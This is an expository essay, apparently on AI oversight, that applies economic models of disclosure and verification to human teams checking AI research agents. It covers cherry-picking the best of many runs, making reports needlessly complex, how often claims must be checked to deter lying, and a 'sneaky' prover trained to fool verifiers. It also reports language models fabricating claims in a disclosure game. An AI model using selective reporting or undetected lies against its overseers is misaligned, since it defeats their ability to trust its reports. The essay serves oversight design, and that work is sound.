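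A claim that a system is "below our risk threshold" shows only which side of the threshold the system is on. Even if the claim is true and well supported, it settles the reader's decision only if the threshold is at least as strict as the reader's own. If the sender chose the threshold, the reader should ask why it was set there and what a stricter one would have shown. A threshold that suits one decision may also be too loose for another. For example, proof that a method's quality is at least 0.6 is not enough for a team that needs 0.8 to use the method on a more dangerous model.

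A team that insists on proof assumes that good agents can supply it. If the best available test can only establish "at least 0.2", the team will reject good methods along with bad ones.

More options help less than one might expect. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study receivers with any finite number of choices. One of their examples has a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. Translated to the research team, the choices might be rejection, a limited trial if the expected quality is at least 0.5, and full use if it is at least 0.75. Suppose the agent values a trial half as much as full use. In the equilibrium that is best for the agent, it proves one of three things:

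- the quality is at most 1/4, and the team rejects the method
- the quality is between 5/16 and 11/16, and the team runs a trial
- the quality is either between 1/4 and 5/16 or above 11/16, and the team puts the method into full use

The third group averages exactly 0.75, so a method with a quality of 0.3 goes into full use while one with a quality of 0.6 gets only a trial. Nobody would write such a claim explicitly, but a report that presents one impressive result and says little about the rest could have a similar effect. Shishkin and colleagues find that games like this one have a fully revealing equilibrium, an equilibrium that is best for the sender, and equilibria that give the sender every payoff in between. Which one arises depends on what the receiver demands. The original chain of unraveling returns when the receiver can respond in arbitrarily fine steps, like the buyer in Milgrom's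 model, who can choose any quantity. A team can approximate this by widening or narrowing a method's use as the evidence changes.

### Proof that earns the sender nothing

In all these cases, the agent with the best method does at least as well by proving it as by staying vague. This is not true when the receiver uses the proof to take back the sender's gain, as in the shopper and monopolist example.

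Suppose shoppers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the product costs nothing to make. If all shoppers stay silent, the monopolist's best price is 0.5, and the average shopper gains 0.125, counting those who don't buy. If they all prove their exact value, they gain nothing. If shoppers with values below 0.5 prove only that their value is below 0.5, the monopolist offers them a price of 0.25 and keeps the price at 0.5 for everyone else. Compared with silence, the average shopper's gain rises from 0.125 to 0.156, and the monopolist's profit rises from 0.25 to 0.31. All three patterns are equilibria. In the fully revealing one, the monopolist assumes that anyone who is vague has the highest value consistent with what they have shown.

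Ali and colleagues find the same structure in bargaining. One side proposes a policy and always wants more of it, while the other can veto the proposal and keep things as they are. Suppose a safety committee thinks it best to release a model to 300 users, and considers 600 users exactly as bad as no release. If the committee proves this, the product team will propose 600, and the committee will be no better off than if it had blocked the release. For games like these, they prove that if a disclosure policy fixed in advance could give the two sides a certain pair of payoffs, some equilibrium closely approximates that pair.

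An AI research agent has no reason to volunteer logs proving how little computing time it needed for an experiment if the team will then allot it exactly that much. A more skeptical team can force the agent to provide this proof, but limiting how the team may use the evidence gives the agent a reason to want to provide it. The United States adopted such a limit in 2008, when Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. A team could promise that an agent that documents a saving in computing time can keep part of it for its next experiment. The team has to make this promise binding before the agent reports, because once it has seen the logs it will want to cut the allotment to the minimum.

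## Choosing the best results from many

In most of the cases so far, the sender had a single record and chose how much of it to show. An AI agent that can easily rerun an experiment may have dozens of records, while the human team has time to read only a few. The agent can hand over as many results as the team asked for, all of them genuine, and still mislead the team by choosing which ones to include.

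Milgrom's 1981 paper already modeled this. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the model in an experiment. The sender knows the state and sees N noisy results, each more likely to be good when the state is good. The sender can show the receiver up to K of these results but cannot alter them. The receiver knows N and K and tries to estimate the state, and the sender wants that estimate to be as high as possible. K may be small because the receiver has little time or because an outside checker can verify only so many results.

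In this model the sender can mislead the receiver by concealment, which means showing fewer than K results, or by selection, which means showing the best K of the N results. If K equals N, the sender can only conceal, which leaves a visible gap. If N is much larger than K, the sender can show K good results and leave no gap to make the receiver suspicious. Unraveling cannot be complete either, because the K results shown never prove what the others were.

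### One success out of N

Suppose a run of the agent's experiment succeeds with probability 0.9 if its method works and 0.3 if it doesn't. The agent does N runs and shows the team one, choosing a success if there is one. At least one run succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1^N if the method works and 1 − 0.7^N if it doesn't. Seeing a success should multiply the team's odds that the method works by the ratio of the first probability to the second.

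| Number of runs | Chance of having a success to show, if the method works | The same, if it doesn't | A success multiplies the odds by | Belief that the method works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

The team sees the same genuine success in each row. After ten runs, that success is almost no evidence that the method works, because an agent with a useless method would nearly always have at least one success too.

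A team that knows N can make this correction itself and won't be misled on average, though it may learn very little. A team that wrongly assumes there was only one run will triple its odds that the method works, when it should barely change them. Showing more results makes the mistake worse if the team still ignores the selection. If the agent shows three successes and the team assumes they were the only runs, it multiplies the odds by 27. If they were the best three of ten, it should multiply them by only 1.6, because a useless method yields at least three successes in ten runs 62% of the time.

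If the team doesn't know N but has some idea of the possibilities, it can average over them. Suppose it thinks one run and ten runs are equally likely. A success then multiplies the odds by about 1.5. That is half the correct multiplier for an agent that ran the test once, and far more than the correct one for an agent that picked the best of ten. Farina and colleagues work out a simple case with an unknown N, two states, two possible results and K equal to 1, and find that their main predictions about changes in N and K still hold.

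Assuming the worst forces full disclosure when an agent has one record to show, but it works badly when the agent can choose among N runs. The worst assumption is that N is enormous, in which case a success carries no information, and an agent that succeeded on its only run gets no credit. That agent would gain by proving that it ran the test only once. If every agent could prove its own N, unraveling would start again, this time with agents disclosing N. But a record of the successful run cannot prove that no other runs took place.

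### When selection informs more

In the example above, a receiver who knows N learns less as N rises, though this need not hold in general. If working and useless methods are equally common and the team goes ahead whenever it sees a success, its decision is right 80% of the time with one run, 67% with three and 51% with ten.

If the test is harder, so that a working method passes half the time and a useless one 10% of the time, the team is right 70% of the time with one run. This rises to 80% if the agent shows the best of three runs, then falls to 67% with ten and barely above 50% with fifty. A working method often fails this test, so a single failure is weak evidence against a method. Three attempts give a working method a fair chance to pass, so failing all three is much stronger evidence. Farina and colleagues call this the revelation effect. The opposing imitation effect is that more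 attempts also make a useless method more likely to pass. In their model, the imitation effect always outweighs the revelation effect once there are enough attempts.

In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) found that, under certain circumstances, limiting a sender's freedom to choose what to show makes disclosure more informative. Farina and colleagues credit them with showing that, when the sender shows one of N results, each good or bad, informativeness need not fall steadily as N rises.

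When results fall on a continuous scale, whether selection helps the reader depends on the distribution of the noise. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare a reader who sees random data with one who sees the same amount of data, chosen as the highest values from a larger batch. The reader of selected data always does better if the noise is normally distributed, and always does worse if it is exponential, with a long tail of very high values.

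A reader who knows that a result is the best of N can subtract the average boost from selection, so the remaining error depends on how much the best result varies around its average. Suppose each score is the method's true quality plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.59, so after correction it is a more precise guide to quality than a single score. If the noise is exponential with the same standard deviation, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24, so even after correction it is less precise than a single score.

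Di Tillio and colleagues prove that with normal noise, the selected data reveal the state completely as N grows without limit. In Farina and colleagues' model, the selected data end up revealing nothing, because there are only a few possible results and even a bad method gets the highest one if it tries often enough. Many benchmarks also have a maximum score, and their model is the better guide when weak methods can sometimes reach that score by luck.

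The benefit under normal noise also depends on knowing N. The best of fifty scores is on average 2.25 too high, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. A team that doesn't know whether it is looking at the best of ten or the best of fifty could be off by 0.7, which is more than the standard deviation of 0.59 that made selection look attractive. Di Tillio and colleagues find that another kind of selection, truncation, harms the reader when the noise is normal. Under truncation, the reader sees only results above some bar.

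Whether selection is good for a reader also depends on the decision the reader faces. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, had participants play a researcher and an evaluator. A treatment was equally likely to work or fail at each of two sites, and the evaluator cared about the average over both. The researcher could secretly learn the result at one site before choosing where to run the official trial. A researcher who uses this information well reports a success three times in four instead of half the time, so after a success the evaluator should estimate the average effect at 2/3 rather than 3/4. A failure then proves that the treatment fails at both sites. In theory, selection therefore helps an evaluator who would approve the treatment without any trial, because a failure shows when to refuse, and hurts one who needs strong evidence to approve. The participants'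 results mostly fitted this pattern, but the researchers gained from the secret information in every version, including some where it should have hurt them if the evaluator were fully rational.

Degan and colleagues also cite a field example in which the company behind Opower, an energy-saving programme, chose the first ten sites for its trials. The results from those sites significantly overstated the effect at the next 101.

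### An experiment with urns

Farina and colleagues tested the N-and-K model with 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University, who played 30 rounds each. In each round a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn 45% of the balls carried the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D, and the yellow urn had the same percentages in reverse. The sender saw the colour of the urn and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this estimate was higher, and receivers did better when it was more accurate. K was 1 or 3, and N was equal to K, 10 or 50, which made six versions, and each participant played only one.

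The theory predicts that senders will show their K best balls. Other equilibria exist, including one where senders show nothing and receivers treat any ball as a bad sign. A sender with a red urn can't break out of that equilibrium because, unlike the salesman with hard evidence in Milgrom's model, they can't prove that the urn is red. Farina and colleagues exclude such equilibria by requiring that better evidence lead to higher guesses. It did in 90% of the comparisons they could make in their data.

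They measured informativeness as the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess, where 0 means the guesses carry no information and 1 means they are always right. The results below, other than the predictions, come from the last 15 rounds. For the mean grade, an A counts as 4 and a D as 1, and a missing ball counts as a D.

| | K = 1, N = 1 | K = 1, N = 10 | K = 1, N = 50 | K = 3, N = 3 | K = 3, N = 10 | K = 3, N = 50 |
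|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted informativeness | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Actual informativeness | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Informativeness if receivers had made no mistakes | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Balls shown, as a share of K | 66% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 95% | 97% |
| Mean grade of the balls shown | 2.31 | 3.63 | 3.61 | 2.27 | 3.24 | 3.54 |
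| Receivers' average overestimate, in percentage points | 6.6 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 12.1 |

The predictions for K = 3 illustrate the revelation and imitation effects. With ten balls, a sender with a red urn has three As to show about 90% of the time and a sender with a yellow urn 7% of the time, so three As are strong evidence of a red urn. With fifty balls, a sender with a yellow urn has three As to show 89% of the time, so three As are very weak evidence.

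As N grew, senders shifted from withholding balls to choosing the best ones to show, much as the theory predicts. When N equalled K, they left out about a third of the balls they could have shown. When N was 10 or 50, they left out almost none, and the mean grade rose from about 2.3 to well above 3. Choosing balls at random would have given 2.5.

Receivers were more cautious when N was larger, but not cautious enough. With K = 1, receivers who saw an A put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when N was 1, which is exactly right if senders always show their ball. When N was 50, they put it at 64%, but the right answer would have been 50% if every sender had shown its best ball.

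Receivers made mistakes of about the same size after selected evidence as after concealed evidence. They overestimated by 10 to 15 points after seeing no balls in the versions where N equalled K, and by 5 to 12 points after seeing a full set of selected balls. But selection did more damage overall, because receivers met selected evidence in nearly every round when N was large, and met concealed evidence only about a third of the time even in the versions that encouraged it. Farina and colleagues explain both mistakes with a simple model in which some receivers reason correctly and the rest take whatever they see at face value.

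Feedback did not remove these mistakes, even though participants saw the urn's colour and every ball the sender had drawn after each round. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, similar feedback had almost eliminated receivers' errors about silence by the final rounds. A plausible reason for the difference is that receivers can learn from a hidden number at once, while a lucky A from a yellow urn looks like any other A until they have seen many of them.

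### Senders who would not mislead

Even so, when N was 50, senders revealed more than the theory predicts, because of a minority of them. Farina and colleagues used an algorithm to sort senders into three groups by how their choices differed from the prediction. Senders in one group, which they call deception-averse, showed their best balls only when the urn was red, and often showed their worst when it was yellow. This group made up 9% of senders with K = 3 and N = 10, 17% with K = 3 and N = 50, and 18% with K = 1 and N = 1.

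This restraint reduced senders' earnings. With K = 3 and N = 50, deception-averse senders earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who played roughly as predicted. With N = 10, the two groups earned 32 and 60. A research team would benefit from an agent with the same restraint, but training that rewards an agent for how much the team relies on its reports will tend to penalise that restraint, much as the experiment's payoffs did.

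### Why a duty to show K results does little

The usual remedy for concealment is to require disclosure. Here, that would mean requiring the sender to show exactly K results. When N is 10 or 50, this rule would change almost nothing, because senders already show between 95% and 100% of the results they are allowed to show.

The rule has more effect when K equals N, but the effect is not always good. Some deception-averse senders left out a good ball when the urn was yellow. This gave receivers accurate information, and the rule would prevent it. Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for the one-ball version. Informativeness stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept guessing as before, and rose to 0.34 if the rule helped them read the evidence correctly.

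Raising K works better. In the earlier example with ten runs, seeing one success multiplies the odds by 1.03, seeing three by 1.6 and seeing five by 6.7. If the team sees all ten runs, and nine succeeded and one failed, the odds rise by a factor of about 2,800. Farina and colleagues prove that, for a given N, a larger K always makes the equilibrium more informative. But K was small in the first place because the receiver's time is limited. A summary such as "nine of ten runs succeeded" saves time, but someone then has to verify it. Farina and colleagues compare such a summary to a nutrition label, which condenses a lot of data but loses some detail.

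A receiver can also reduce N by specifying which results the sender must report. This takes away the sender's freedom to choose, but it can also remove the revelation effect. With K = 3, cutting N from 10 to 3 would lower predicted informativeness from 0.85 to 0.70.

### Private entries in a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, and the resulting ranking is influential in the press and the industry. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tracked unnamed models on the site from January to March 2025. They identified 27 that Meta was testing before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. LMArena published scores only for models that became public, so a developer could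 test many variants and appear in the ranking with one. Meta tested at least 27 variants (N) and had one in the ranking (K), and readers of the ranking did not know N.

To find out how much this could matter, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them in the ranking. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

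LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the two copies overlap. They do, at about 20 points either way, and the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who keeps the higher score benefits from that noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

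Other estimates vary widely. LMArena simulated 50 identical entries with 3,000 votes each and estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing quality and reported a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one estimate and about 100 points for 10 in another. LMArena replied that the original simulation depended on a spread that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily.

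The two sides were partly measuring different things. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a fair point for readers who only want to know how good the released model is, and new votes after the release will remove the luck. It is less reassuring for readers who use the ranking to compare developers, because a developer with weaker models on average can overtake a stronger rival that entered only once.

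A published score can also belong to a model that the public never gets. In April 2025, LMArena said that the Llama 4 entry in its ranking was a version customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated privilege of a few companies and found no academic laboratory using it. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many variants as the system can handle. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena was defending its own product, and several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which enters models in the ranking, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge in the paper. LMArena also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

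Singh and colleagues want the operator to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once. LMArena, now called Arena, has adopted a milder remedy. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants in private and withdraw them. If a developer then releases one of those models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The developer can't use the new votes to choose which model to release, so they correct the score without anyone having to know N. But the policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants, so readers still can't tell whether a top score came from a developer's only attempt or one of 27.

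## Evidence that is costly or hard to check

Even if Arena published the score of every variant a developer had tried, most readers would probably still look only at the top few lines of its ranking. Correcting a score for selection takes some statistics and about an hour. An AI agent's full logs pose the same problem on a larger scale. They may be genuine and complete, which makes them hard evidence in all the models discussed so far, but a human team that can't follow them learns no more than it would from a bare assertion.

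### Readers who can't follow the proof

In the earlier example, agents' quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and every agent has a complete record and loses 0.1 by showing it. If every reader can follow the record, only agents below 0.2 stay silent. Suppose instead that only a share m of readers can follow it. The rest can't tell it from padding that any agent could send, so they set their reliance at 0.5 whatever they receive. An agent at the cutoff t gains t/2 from each reader who understands, or mt/2 on average. This must equal the 0.1 it loses, so the cutoff is 0.2/m. If half the readers understand, agents below 0.4 stay silent. If only one in five does, the cutoff reaches 1 and even the best agent shows nothing.

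Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, reach a similar conclusion about sellers. In earlier models, where every customer understands what the seller discloses, a legal duty to disclose has no role because either sellers disclose anyway or nobody prefers the duty. If too few customers understand, voluntary disclosure may fail, and a duty then benefits the customers who understand, doesn't affect the others and harms the seller. The example with the agents works the same way. If all of them must publish their records, competent readers learn each method's quality, the others stay at 0.5, and each agent loses 0.1 while average reliance stays the same. A rule that agents must publish their logs therefore does little for a team with nobody competent to read them.

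Whether a reader can follow a proof depends partly on the effort of both reader and writer. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, give the example of a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. For someone who has one minute or knows little mathematics, the proof is no better than cheap talk, and they can rely only on the author's reputation. It becomes closer to hard evidence as the reader brings more ability, time and interest, and as the author writes more carefully. In their model, the probability that the reader absorbs the content is the writer's effort multiplied by the reader's effort. If either makes no effort, nothing gets across, and each has less reason to try when the other isn't trying. If starting to communicate takes effort of its own, a small drop in one side's interest can end communication altogether.

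Their model also shows how trust can hurt the reader. Suppose a method is worth 1 to the team if it works and −1 if it does harm, and the agent gains whenever the team adopts it but doesn't know whether it works. If the team thinks the method has a 45% chance of working, it won't adopt it without understanding it, so the agent has to explain it well. If the explanation gets through 60% of the time, the team can expect 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, minus the effort of reading. If the team starts at 55%, it will adopt the method without reading the explanation. An explanation could then only talk the team out of adopting it, so the agent makes no effort to explain, the team has no reason to read, and it can expect only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

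Dewatripont and Tirole contrast this kind of approval with decisions that the reader can't carry out without understanding the material, as when a mathematician wants to generalise the theorem. The writer then has to explain the material even to a reader who trusts them. A research team could get the same effect by requiring one of its members to rebuild a method from the agent's report before anyone uses it.

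### Complexity as a hiding place

Senders can also make true reports needlessly hard to read. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) changed their earlier game so that the sender had to report the secret number, between 1 and 10, but could choose whether the report contained anywhere from 1 to 20 numbers. The computer then picked that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number, and the receiver had 60 seconds to guess it. In the main sessions, 294 people played 30 rounds in changing roles, and after every round they saw the secret number and the length of the report. If receivers treat long reports as bad news, the use of long reports should unravel as silence does, until only senders with a 1 choose them.

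Senders with a 1 or 2 instead chose reports of 15 numbers or more over 72% of the time, and more than half of them chose the full 20. Senders with a 9 or 10 mostly sent a single number. Receivers guessed 1.2 too high on average when the number was 1, and 0.9 too high when it was 2. After reports of 15 numbers or more, they guessed 4.2 on average, while the true average was 3.7.

The receivers did know that long reports usually came from low numbers. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards how senders had behaved, their answers implied that a receiver who saw only the length of such a report should guess about 2.5. But they seem to have trusted their own arithmetic too much. Of the 160 people who took a test of four such sums, 34% got all of them right and 42% thought they had, although their estimates of how others had done were accurate on average. A receiver who is too sure that a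 long sum comes to 6 won't adjust enough for what its length implies. The published version of *Complex Disclosure* more cautiously allows that naivety about senders' motives could also explain the mistakes.

Feedback helped receivers less than it had when senders could stay silent. Over the 30 rounds, receivers reduced their overestimates of long reports by about half. In the last ten rounds, senders with a 5 or lower still used more than ten numbers on average.

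A long report was never necessary in this experiment, but in research a full account of a training method is long for good reasons. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who must make a report more complex to make it more informative, but who can also add uninformative complexity. A reader therefore can't treat length alone as bad news. AI agents make this problem worse because they can write, in minutes, a 200-page appendix that takes a person a week to read.

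### Checking one item

A team that can't check everything can still choose what to check. Suppose a method has a score on each of two tests, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the team wants to adopt it if the scores add up to at least 1. The agent knows both scores and can claim anything, and the team has time to rerun one test. If the team always reruns the first test and adopts the method when that score is at least 1/2, it makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, prove that the best rule is to let the agent choose the test and require a score of at least 2/3. The team is then wrong only a sixth of the time, such as when it rejects a method that scores 0.6 on both tests or adopts one that scores 0.7 and 0.1. The threshold is higher because the agent will pick the better test, as senders did in the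 urn experiment.

How much one check can achieve depends on the question. In another of their examples, an employer wants to hire only workers who did well in both previous jobs, but can interview just one former employer. Someone who did well in only one job can still claim to have done well in both. Any claim the employer accepts is confirmed for one job at most, so one of the two weaker candidates could pass the same check. Under any rule, the chances of a mistake with the three types of worker (those who did well in both jobs, only the first, or only the second) therefore add up to at least 1. Even so, with two jobs to choose from, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. Rejecting everyone is wrong only when the worker did well in both jobs. Requiring workers to claim success in both jobs and checking one at random is wrong at most half the time when the worker did not do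 well in both, and never otherwise. The smaller of these two overall error rates can't exceed one third.

Random checks work best when neither of two pieces of evidence is very informative alone. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Neither testimony settles the matter alone, but a lawyer who has to describe both can't know which one the judge will examine.

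Glazer and Rubinstein's listener can only accept or reject. If the agent's payoff changes gradually with what the team believes, one check can reveal far more. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows that in many cases a receiver who randomly chooses what to check can learn everything the sender knows. For example, suppose a method has a grade from 0 to 4 on each of two properties, and the agent's payoff is the sum of the grades the team credits to the method. The team asks for both grades and checks one. If that claim is false, the team credits the grade it found and assumes 0 for the other.

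Suppose the true grades are 2 and 1, so honesty earns 3, and the agent considers claiming 2 and 4. If the team tosses a coin to choose which property to check, half the time it confirms the 2 and credits 6, and half the time it finds the 1 and credits only 1. Lying then earns 3.5 on average, more than honesty. The team can instead check each property with probability proportional to its claimed grade. It then checks the claimed 4 two thirds of the time, and the lie earns 2.67 on average. Under this rule no false claim earns more on average than honesty, whatever the true grades, so one check is enough to reveal both.

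Carroll and Egorov also show that this fails when the payoff function is strictly supermodular, meaning that a high grade on one property is worth more if the other grade is high too. Suppose the payoff is the product of the two grades. An agent with grades of 2 and 0 earns nothing by being honest, so it may as well claim two 2s and hope that the team checks the true one. The team would always have to check the second property to deter this agent, and always check the first to deter an agent with grades of 0 and 2, so it cannot deter both. Many safety claims have a similar structure. For example, a monitor that catches every attack is of little use if the model it watches can switch it off.

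### How often to check

In these models the sender loses only the benefit of its lie, or the credit for the rest of the report. If the team can impose a larger loss, it can check less. Let a false claim gain the agent g if the team misses it and cost the agent L if the team catches it, and let honesty earn 0. If the chance of detection is d, lying earns (1 − d)g − dL on average. Honesty does at least as well when

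d ≥ g / (g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 9, the agent needs to face a 10% chance of detection. But if a check catches only one false claim in five, the team has to check half of all claims to reach 10%.

| Loss from a detected false claim, if an undetected one gains 1 | Share of claims to check if a check always catches a false one | If it catches half | If it catches one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | not enough even at 100% |
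| 4 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Wrongly condemning honest claims raises the required rate of checking further. If L is 9 and a check catches one false claim in five but also condemns one honest claim in twenty, the team has to check 65% of claims instead of 50%, because honesty becomes less attractive.

A loss of 9 can come from forfeiting the credit for a report's other nine claims. Suppose a report makes ten claims worth 1 each, and the team checks one at random and throws out the whole report if that claim is false. An agent with nine true claims earns 9 if it leaves out the tenth. If it fakes the tenth, it earns 10 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, which also averages 9. An agent with only four true claims earns 4 if it reports just those, and also averages 4 if it fakes the other six, since it then earns 10 four times in ten. One check per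 report is just enough to remove the average gain from lying, provided that the check never misses a false claim.

It is less clear what else an AI agent could lose. Companies face fines and researchers can lose their jobs, but an agent has no savings or career. The team can stop relying on it, and since copies of one model behave much alike, a lie by one copy is a reason to distrust the work of all of them. Discarding all that work would make L very large. But a team that has already built on a thousand of those results will be reluctant to discard them, and a penalty the team won't carry out doesn't deter lying.

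During training, developers can set L directly, as a penalty in the score that the system learns to raise. But the penalty applies only to the lies that checks catch, so training may favour lies that they miss. If the share of false claims a check catches falls from one in five to one in ten, a team with L = 9 has to check every claim. The gain g can also vary. A false claim that gets an unsafe system released could be worth far more to an agent with a hidden aim than anything the team could take away. If g were 99 and L were 9, the chance of detection would have to be about 92%.

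Senders may still tell milder lies when lying is costly. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik finds that however high the cost, senders almost always claim to be better than they are, and some of the best can't be told apart.

### When only some claims can be proved

Partial verifiability lies between cheap talk and hard evidence. Some false or misleading reports can be ruled out and others can't, as with the earlier tests that proved a quality of "at least 3" but couldn't separate a 3 from a 5. In that example, the agent knew its quality from the start. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies the case where the sender first decides, without being observed, how much to find out.

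In his main example, put in terms of a research team, the team and the agent both start by giving a method a 25% chance of working. The agent can then run any tests it likes, in private and at no cost. Afterwards it can either say nothing or, if the chance is at least 50%, prove that it is. The agent earns nothing if the team's final estimate is below 40%, 1 if it is at least 40% but below 80%, and 3 if it is 80% or above.

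If the team could watch the tests, the agent would choose ones that leave the chance at either 0 or 80%. The chance has to average 25%, so the tests would end at 80% in 31% of cases. In private, though, the agent could loosen the tests so that they end at 70%, which would happen more often, and show the same proof. The team therefore can't take the proof to mean 80%, or any other chance above 50%. In equilibrium the agent runs tests that leave the chance at 0 or exactly 50%, and the team correctly infers which. The agent reveals everything it has learned, but it has learned only as much as it needed for the proof.

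The agent would do better if it could prove more. If it could also prove a chance of at least 90%, it would run tests that end at 0 or 90%, and its average payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. If the strongest claim it could prove were "at least 30%", which would earn it nothing, one equilibrium would be to learn nothing and report nothing.

Escudé finds that the receiver does best when the sender can prove that it is certain but can't prove any weaker claim. The sender then keeps testing until it knows the answer. This result assumes that testing can reach certainty for free, which no test for deception can do. Still, a team that certifies results at a modest standard may give agents a reason to stop testing once they reach it.

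### Language models with a budget for checks

In their main tournament, Mahmud and colleagues had five language models play MixTalk, a game in which senders can combine cheap talk with checkable claims. Each case had 12 attributes in the small version and 24 in the large one, and the receiver could check half of them with tools. The receiver lost points for checking, and the maximum number of checks ranged from two to four in the small version and from three to eight in the large one. The sender received a penalty if a check exposed a false claim. Every model played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing in each version.

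The receivers' estimates were almost equally accurate, with scores between 0.83 and 0.86 in the small version and between 0.75 and 0.77 in the large one. The receivers differed mainly in how many points they used on checks. In the small version, GPT-4.1 mini used 1.03 points on checks and had an average payoff of −0.20, while GPT-5 mini used 0.28 and had an average payoff of 0.56. GPT-5 mini was also the most likely to disbelieve true claims.

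Good senders tended to be poor receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best sender in the small version, where it invented and exaggerated freely, but it did less well in the large version, where receivers caught it more often. Grok 4.1 Fast was the best sender in the large version, and Mahmud and colleagues report that it fabricated about as much as Kimi but got caught far less often. GPT-4.1 mini never fabricated or exaggerated, but its average payoff as a sender was 0.46, against 0.52 for Grok and Kimi, so the penalty did not make honesty the best strategy under these payoffs.

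Mahmud and colleagues told the Grok receiver how often the best receivers had made checks and how much they had spent. In the large version, the receiver then spent 19% less on checks and its payoff rose by 6%, with no loss of accuracy.

Unlike a research team, the receivers knew the sender's aims, how common each attribute was, and which claims their tools could check. The penalty was also just a number in the game, so the results can't show what would deter a deployed system.

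### Training answers to be checkable

Developers can also train a system to produce evidence that its checker can follow. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) proposed this, drawing on interactive proofs from computer science. A strong but untrusted model, the prover, argues for a given answer whether or not it is right, and a weaker but trusted model, the verifier, tries to decide correctly. If training goes well, the verifier comes to accept only arguments that a prover can't construct for a wrong answer, which in disclosure terms turns cheap talk into hard evidence.

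Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They alternated between training small verifiers and training two provers, a "helpful" one rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" one rewarded for wrong solutions that fooled it. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people checking solutions under time limits judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. But they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so the training also made that prover better at deceiving people. The method also produced somewhat less accurate solutions than rewarding correct answers alone.

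More recent work has used trained verifiers to improve the proofs themselves. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model to find faults in mathematical proofs, then used its verdicts to reward a second model, the prover, that writes them. As the prover improved, DeepSeek used more computing power for verification so that the verifier could keep up. With a large amount of computing, the system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The verifier didn't have to be weaker than the prover, so the results are stronger evidence that verifiers can improve proofs than that people will be able to follow them. Expert graders also largely agree on what counts as a correct proof, so the verifier can learn from their judgments in a way it couldn't for claims about a model's honesty.

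## Rival informants and debate

A team that can't follow an agent's evidence can reward a second agent for finding faults in the first agent's case. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that this kind of competition brings out all the relevant information, and found that the answer depends on the receiver. A well-informed receiver who reasons strategically may not need competition, because skepticism toward a single sender can be enough. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated receiver, but if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the receiver's need for skill and prior knowledge.

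### A defender and a refuter

In the earlier example of a method with a quality grade from 1 to 5, suppose two agents hold the same complete records. The defender gains when the team relies more on the method, and the refuter gains when it relies less. The team has no skepticism and sets its reliance at the average of the grades that nobody has ruled out, so it starts at 3.

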